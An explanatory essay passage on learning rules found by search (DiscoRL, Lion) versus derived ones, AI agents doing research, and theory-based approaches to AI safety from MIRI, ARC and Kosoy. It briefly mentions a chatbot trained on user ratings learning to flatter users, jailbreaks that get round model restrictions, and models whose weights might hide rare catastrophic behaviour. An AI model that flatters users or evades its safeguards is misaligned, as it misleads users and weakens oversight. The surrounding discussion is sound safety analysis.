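Lion is a formula that fits on three lines. DiscoRL is a reinforcement learning rule stored in the weights of a neural network. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, who published it in Nature, found it by following a gradient instead of making random changes.

A small example shows how a computer can use gradients to improve a learning rule. The single weight from the opening section has loss (θ − 3)² and starts at 0. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves it to 6η, where the loss is (6η − 3)². The slope of this loss with respect to η is 12(6η − 3), or −28.8 when η is 0.1, so a slightly higher learning rate would give a lower loss. Repeatedly subtracting 0.01 times the slope from η takes it from 0.1 to 0.39, 0.47 and then 0.49. It settles at 0.5, the learning rate at which the weight reaches the minimum in one step.

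DiscoRL replaces η with a neural network called the meta-network. An agent playing a game outputs probabilities for its actions, along with extra predictions with no predefined meaning. The meta-network takes these outputs and the agent's actions and rewards, and produces targets for the agent to move towards. Many agents learn this way at once, each in its own game. The computer then calculates how changing the meta-network would have raised their rewards, and adjusts it.

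In 2020, Oh, Hessel and colleagues used a similar method in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* to learn a rule from toy problems alone, and the rule transferred to Atari games with some success. DiscoRL's designers used far more computation and harder games, training one version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and another, Disco103, on 103 games from three collections. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, puts the computation for Disco103 at 2,048 processor cores for 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours.

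DeepMind tested Disco57 on two collections of games not used to discover it, and both versions on three further games, including NetHack and Sokoban. It reports that DiscoRL beat or matched the best human-designed rules on several benchmarks, and that the rule improved as the number and variety of training games grew. The researchers later studied the extra predictions and found that they anticipated events such as large rewards.

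Gaspard, an independent researcher, ran a much smaller outside test. He compared Disco103 with DQN, an older algorithm that people designed, and with GREMLIN, his own rule, which he had trained on 16 games generated by random neural networks. The average scores of five agents were:

| Game | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 47 | 94 | 188 |
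| Breakout | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 did better than DQN on only two of the six games, and its lead on Seaquest was small compared with the variation between agents. Gaspard's agents had small networks, read the Atari console's memory instead of the screen, and trained for 4 million steps, far fewer than DeepMind's agents, so these results don't refute DeepMind's. But they suggest that the rule's advantage depends on conditions like those in which DeepMind found it.

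The one-weight example has the same weakness. If the loss becomes 10(θ − 3)², the discovered learning rate of 0.5 sends the weight from 0 to 30, and later steps take it further away. Newton's method reaches 3 in one step on both losses because it divides the gradient by the curvature. A search over many losses could find this rule too, but only if the search space included it and the losses had different curvatures. Someone who derives the rule can tell in advance that it will work on both losses.

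A discovered rule may also face conditions that were not part of its training. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) studies Disco103 in cooperative games, where each agent's learning changes what its teammate experiences. Following a gradient may not be the best way to search for a rule, since it improves a single rule in small steps. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025), Goldie, Wang and colleagues point out that researchers had hardly compared different ways of learning such rules.

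### What AI agents now do in research

Language models that write and run code can search a much larger space, since they can propose any program. The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. Anthropic gives each new model code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of 4 times.

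These self-reported figures measure how much faster code runs, not the discovery of new principles of learning. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and cautions against reading it as a speedup of real training runs.

A second experiment, also self-reported, gave agents more freedom. They had to find ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Two researchers working for about a week closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it, after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computation. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

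Outside researchers have found a similar divide. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and extra computing for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

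The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed directions close to the authors' own, then dismissed them after testing on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws in the research design, the agents mostly added caveats. GPT-5.6 Sol, working with different software on one of the questions, failed in nearly all the same ways.

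Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Even so, these failures are directly relevant to theory, because a theorist has to decide which simplification is worth studying and what evidence would count against it. No automatic score exists for either decision.

Anthropic has some evidence that models' judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a poor direction and asked models for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the suggestion from Anthropic's best model above the researcher's own next move 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, it rated the models' suggestions higher about 20% of the time.

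### Would cheap experiments make theory unnecessary?

Anthropic argues that AI rarely advances through sudden insight. Researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and agents are increasingly good at each step. On this view, progress depends mainly on how many experiments a laboratory can run and how quickly it gets the results. A theory that saves a few weeks of tuning would then matter little, because agents could do the tuning overnight.

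This plausibly explains much past progress, since the largest measured gains came from empirical work. But speeding up one part of research doesn't speed up the others. Suppose choosing what to study takes 10% of a project's time. If everything else becomes 50 times faster, the whole project becomes about 8.5 times faster, and no further speedup of that part can bring the total above 10. Anthropic says it has already met such a bottleneck, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

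When ideas are easier to generate, lucky results also become more common. Suppose 1,000 variants of an optimiser are all equally good, and chance moves the loss in a small run by about 0.01 either way. The best-scoring variant will look about 0.032 better than average, compared with 0.015 if only ten were tested. Agents can expose most of this luck by repeating the test with new random starts, but repeating it on a model that takes months to train is slow and requires a lot of compute.

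*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers for language models, raises the same concern about methods discovered on small models. Whether they transfer depends on how well the small tests match the full run's gradients, scale and hardware. Agents could extrapolate from runs at several model sizes, as engineers do, but a derived scaling rule such as μP saves more of these runs as the number of candidates grows.

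### What people still have to supply

Someone also has to decide what counts as success in a search. In *AutoML-Zero*, scoring programs on one task produced a memorised answer, while scoring them on many tasks produced a learning algorithm. DiscoRL can find better ways to gain reward, but it cannot check whether the reward measures what people want. A chatbot trained on user ratings may learn to flatter users, and a more efficient learning rule would make it learn this sooner.

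Gaspard's games are random, but human choices still affect the score. He designed the family of games by hand, and his rule learned only from those in which Double DQN, an existing algorithm designed by people, beat simple strategies. The rule did improve on its untrained starting point in all 26 games he tested.

The search space also limits what a search can find. The programs in *AutoML-Zero* handle one example at a time, so the search could not have found batch normalisation. The search that found Lion allowed only optimisers that use no more memory than AdamW. Letting candidates contain any code removes such limits, but *OPTScientist* (2026) notes that unrestricted searches tend to produce invalid programs and fragile code, while narrow ones find only variants of known methods.

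*OPTScientist* describes a compromise in which AI agents write optimisers in a special language that rules out many errors. The language's building blocks include momentum, structured rescaling of gradients and polar updates (the operation behind Muon). Agents can try polar updates in new combinations partly because theorists had already shown why they might be useful. So a derivation can contribute to a search even when it doesn't determine the final algorithm.

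### When AI does the theory

Automation could also reduce the work that theory requires. Unlike an open-ended research paper, a mathematical proof has a reliable test of success. If an AI system writes a proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step. Such a check would have rejected the faulty proof in the first paper on Adam.

AI systems have already helped produce theory about learning. For example, AI tools drafted the proofs in Li and Teng's 2026 work on approximating Solomonoff's predictor. However, those theorems justify a known practice and don't give a new learning algorithm.

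A checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe real networks. AMSGrad, for instance, has a better theoretical guarantee than Adam but is less popular. To find useful assumptions, theorists have to compare their predictions with experiments, so automated experiments help them too. An agent could vary the width, data and learning rate of a thousand small networks to find where a predicted law fails. It could also remove pieces of evolved programs to find out what each one does, which took people a long time in *AutoML-Zero*.

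Some people conclude that human theorists shouldn't bother, because AI will understand itself before they do. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful and will have more influence in the near term, that progress will more likely come from people working with AI than from AI suddenly solving the problem alone, and that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can follow.

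The first reply is the strongest, because savings from μP don't depend on who makes the next discovery. The second is a forecast, and the failures that Kirgis and colleagues recorded support it for the models they tested. They plan to repeat their experiment with newer ones. The objection is also partly consistent with the theorists' view, because if AI systems did come to understand deep learning, a theory of it would exist. The remaining disagreement would be about whether people should help to find it.

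## Whether a derived learner would be easier to understand and make safe

Safety is one reason people give for wanting to find a theory of learning themselves. They hope that a learner derived from known principles would be easier to understand than today's systems, and therefore easier to control. Whether it would be easier to understand depends on whether they mean the learning rule, what a system has learned by following it, or how the finished system behaves.

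Simon and colleagues compare the study of neural networks to physics, biology and psychology. Learning mechanics would be the physics. Mechanistic interpretability, whose researchers look inside trained networks for the parts that do particular jobs, is the biology. The study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals is the psychology.

A derivation can completely explain the learning rule and leave the rest of the learner obscure. Suppose a source produces bits, each of which is a 1 with probability 90% if an odd number of the previous 20 bits were 1s, and with probability 10% otherwise. Context tree weighting, the exact Bayesian method described earlier, can learn this if its maximum depth is 20. Knowing only 19 of the 20 bits doesn't help predict the next one, so the method needs 1,048,576 separate coins, one for every combination of the 20 bits. After 100 million bits, each combination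 has come up about 95 times on average, and the method predicts almost as well as someone who knows how the source works.

Every step of that learning follows from Bayes' rule, and one sentence describes the resulting behaviour. But the method stores what it has learned in a table of a million pairs of counts, where a typical entry might be 86 ones and 9 zeros. Someone who guessed the pattern could check it against the table, but nobody would find it by reading the entries. A language model's weights are even harder to read, because a single weight has no clear meaning. Designers can also aim for readable contents, as CRATE's did, but deriving a learner doesn't automatically provide them.

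### The case for theory first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where researchers developed logical induction, has long argued that making AI safe requires developing theory first. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* argues that designing an aligned system smarter than humans has "theoretical prerequisites" beyond those for designing a misaligned one. An AI is "aligned" if it pursues the goals people want it to pursue.

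MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrated this in "The Rocket Alignment Problem", a 2018 dialogue set in a world where people want to fly to the moon but don't know Newton's laws. Mathematicians there study how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless planet forever. A critic objects that nobody plans to travel by cannonball. The mathematicians reply that people who can't solve even this case don't understand the problem well enough to aim a rocket. The story is a good argument for studying simple problems, but it assumes that alignment has an undiscovered compact theory, as spaceflight did. Whether such a theory exists is much the same question as whether realism about rationality is correct.

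In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also complain that engineers grow today's AI systems instead of designing them. Engineers understand the process that adjusts the weights, but when a chatbot misbehaves, they can't find the responsible line of code and fix it. The complaint is accurate, but a derived update rule wouldn't be enough to answer it, because what the system learns would still grow from data, as the table of counts in the example did.

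Supporters of MIRI's approach disagree about how the theory would help. Some want to use it to specify a safe AI precisely, which requires a derived learner. Others don't need one, because they hope to use the theory to predict how systems built in other ways will behave, or just to think more clearly about goals and agency.

Even a perfect derivation of an agent wouldn't make it safe. Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher whose work MIRI has supported, told Petillo in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* that AIXI is "very, very, very not safe". She called it perfect only in the sense that it is the most powerful algorithm imaginable under certain assumptions. Someone would still have to give it the right goal. Kosoy says MIRI has since turned to outreach and policy because its members think there is too little time to develop the theory.

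### Planning for AI without new insights

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that researchers should plan for the possibility of "prosaic" advanced AI, which would rely on known methods and reveal nothing fundamentally new about intelligence. He reasoned that building it wouldn't necessarily teach anyone how to align it. It might also arrive sooner than other kinds of advanced AI, leaving less time to prepare, and researchers could already experiment with its simpler predecessors. If they found strong evidence that nobody could align such systems, that would be a reason not to build them.

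Events have largely supported Christiano's guess about how AI would develop. Developers built today's leading models with large transformers, enormous datasets and many experiments, without needing a theory of intelligence. Much safety work is also prosaic. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) reports that teams at most laboratories try to make models safer by adjusting their outputs after the main training run, and estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff do this work.

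None of this shows that the adjustments will be enough. Kosoy calls them a "bandaid method" that works until it fails, and cites jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions. She also argues that AI able to defend people against dangerous AI would have to plan far beyond anything in human text, and nobody knows whether its good behaviour would carry over to such planning. Christiano didn't claim that prosaic alignment would be easy either. He told AXRP (2021), a podcast about risks from AI, that he guessed the possibility of failing to align AI made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation.

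The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded, now works on theory for networks trained in the usual way. It aims to estimate from a network's weights how often the network would do something catastrophic, then train the network to lower that estimate. Ordinary testing can easily miss rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

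ARC has an algorithm that estimates a simple network's average output on random inputs more efficiently than testing does. This result holds on average for networks with random weights, but training gives weights structure. An ARC researcher admits that the group doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of identifying such structure and using it to improve the estimate.

ARC also plans to watch networks as they train. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can extract anything from the code except how the program responds to inputs. If a network's weights hid an algorithm this well, efficient methods could not recover it from the finished network, but a record of how each structure formed might still reveal it. Understanding the training process could help people read what a network has learned, even if knowing the update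 rule alone isn't enough.

### Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme

Kosoy wants to derive safe algorithms by first defining a property that would make an algorithm safe, and then looking for algorithms that provably have it. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* contrasts this with the more popular approach, in which researchers start with an algorithm and try to make it safe.

The proofs often bound an agent's regret, which is the reward it loses by not following the best policy for its environment. If regret over T steps is at most 10√T, for example, the agent's average loss per step is at most 0.1 over 10,000 steps and 0.01 over a million. AIXI is optimal only on average, so it has no such guarantee.

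In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy describes several obstacles to proving these bounds. One is a trap, a situation the agent can never leave. Suppose an agent must choose between two buttons. One gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, the other gives nothing forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. Whatever it does, it loses half of the possible reward, averaged over the two ways the buttons could be assigned, however long it runs.

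Kosoy's proposed remedy, delegative reinforcement learning, lets the agent sometimes pass control to a human adviser and learn from them which actions are safe. One critic asked what would happen if the agent started a project the adviser didn't understand, such as a nuclear reactor. Kosoy suggested having the adviser keep a diary of their reasoning. The adviser wouldn't build a reactor without first seeing an explanation, so an agent that learned from the adviser wouldn't either. This would help only if the adviser could tell a good explanation from a bad one.

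Learning can be slow even when every mistake is reversible and the environment has a short description. Suppose an agent gets a reward only after typing a 20-bit password, and each wrong attempt sends it back to the start. The agent needs about 520,000 attempts on average, or about 10 million keystrokes, even though the password adds only about 20 bits to the description of the environment.

Another obstacle is that the real world is too complicated for an agent to simulate exactly. Kosoy's answer is infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can give a range of probabilities and the agent chooses the action with the best worst case. Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 40% and 80%. It can bet on heads, which pays 1 if it wins, or take a guaranteed 0.45. A Bayesian with a flat prior over the range expects 0.6 from the bet, so it bets. The infra-Bayesian agent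 takes the 0.45, because the bet might be worth only 0.4. It gives up some expected reward, but its reasoning still holds if the coin's bias changes from toss to toss within the range.

The programme has mainly produced definitions and theorems. The work Kosoy lists includes regret bounds for infra-Bayesian versions of bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. It also includes regret bounds for a more general class of decisions. Kosoy has proposed a form of learning in which the learner may give several answers when it is unsure. Shallow Review's *Theory*, which covers research agendas and their recent output, lists six papers from the programme.

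Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda has not produced a practical rival to deep learning. In 2023 she wrote that progress had been good for the effort invested but most of the work still lay ahead. She hopes to find a prior rich enough to describe the real world that still allows efficient learning. If secure cryptography exists, such a prior must leave out many patterns that have short descriptions. One sceptic suspects that no human-level algorithm with strong guarantees exists, because it is hard to see how guarantees for bandit problems would extend to discovering new concepts.

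The theory might be useful without supplying the algorithm. Kosoy told Petillo that researchers could combine it with a future theory of deep learning, or use it as an analogy to guide their work. Deep Q-learning, for example, is modeled on a simpler algorithm that mathematicians understand much better. She also expected dangerous AI to be several decades away, an assumption that looks less safe after recent progress in automated research.

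Even a successful proof would depend on its assumptions. Kosoy compares this to cryptography, where a provably secure system doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. In AI safety, a proof would have to assume something about how the system learns what people value, and that assumption may be much harder to check than the strength of a password.

### Linking training to what a network learns

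*Learning Theory*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a practical reason to study training. A model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely when its inputs change or somebody attacks it, so researchers need to know what determines how it generalises.

Simon and colleagues think a theory of training could help interpretability in two ways. Researchers could use it to test common assumptions, such as that each feature a network recognises corresponds to a direction in its internal activity, and that only a few features matter for any one input. The theory could also explain how features and mechanisms form, much as evolution explains the anatomy of animals. But researchers haven't yet agreed on a mathematical definition of a feature.

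Interpretability has already helped theorists by giving them things to explain. For example, researchers found induction heads, which are parts of a transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict whatever word came after it. Theorists have since studied how induction heads form in simplified models.

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, the source of the learning coefficient λ introduced earlier, offers a more direct connection. After n examples, a Bayesian learner prefers the solution that roughly minimizes n × loss + λ ln n.

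Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, and a complicated one has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 100. The learner overwhelmingly favors the simple solution at 90,000 examples and the complicated one at 120,000, with the switch at about 104,000. The loss falls by only 0.01, but the network may now work in a completely different way. Kosoy worries about changes like this when engineers extrapolate from experiments without a theory, because the earlier trend may give no sign that one is coming.

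Researchers can estimate a local version of λ while a real network trains. In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues did this for a small language model with about 3 million parameters. They found distinct stages of training, which roughly matched the model's progress from common word pairs to longer phrases and then to induction heads. George Wang and colleagues measured the coefficient separately for individual attention heads and found that its changes reflected how the heads specialised.

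This work links training to learned content better than most theories do, but it is still limited. The coefficient can show that a network's structure has changed, but not what the new structure does. The 2026 theorem by Troiani and Murfet does not help anyone interpret a particular network either. The underlying theory describes Bayesian learning, and the evidence connecting it to gradient descent is largely experimental.

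### Would a successful theory speed up dangerous AI?

A theory that made learning easier to understand would probably also help people build more powerful systems. Kosoy declined to speculate to Petillo about what would make AI more powerful because she didn't think it was good to make that information public. Simon and colleagues want their theory to support safety work, but also to speed up training and improve performance for the same amount of computation. MIRI announced in 2018 that it would keep most new research private by default. Secrecy can slow the spread of dangerous ideas, but it prevents outsiders from finding mistakes.

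One reply is that capable AI will arrive even if theorists don't publish their work. Kosoy argues that trial and error tends to produce capable agents, as evolution did, because capability helps an agent succeed in many environments, but that no similar pressure favours human values. If she is right, withholding theory will delay powerful AI only slightly and deprive safety researchers of tools they need.

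This reply is fairly convincing for work such as ARC's attempts to estimate rare failures, which would not obviously make a model more capable. It is weaker for theories of training in general. μP already reduces the compute needed to tune large models, while most of the promised safety benefits have yet to appear.
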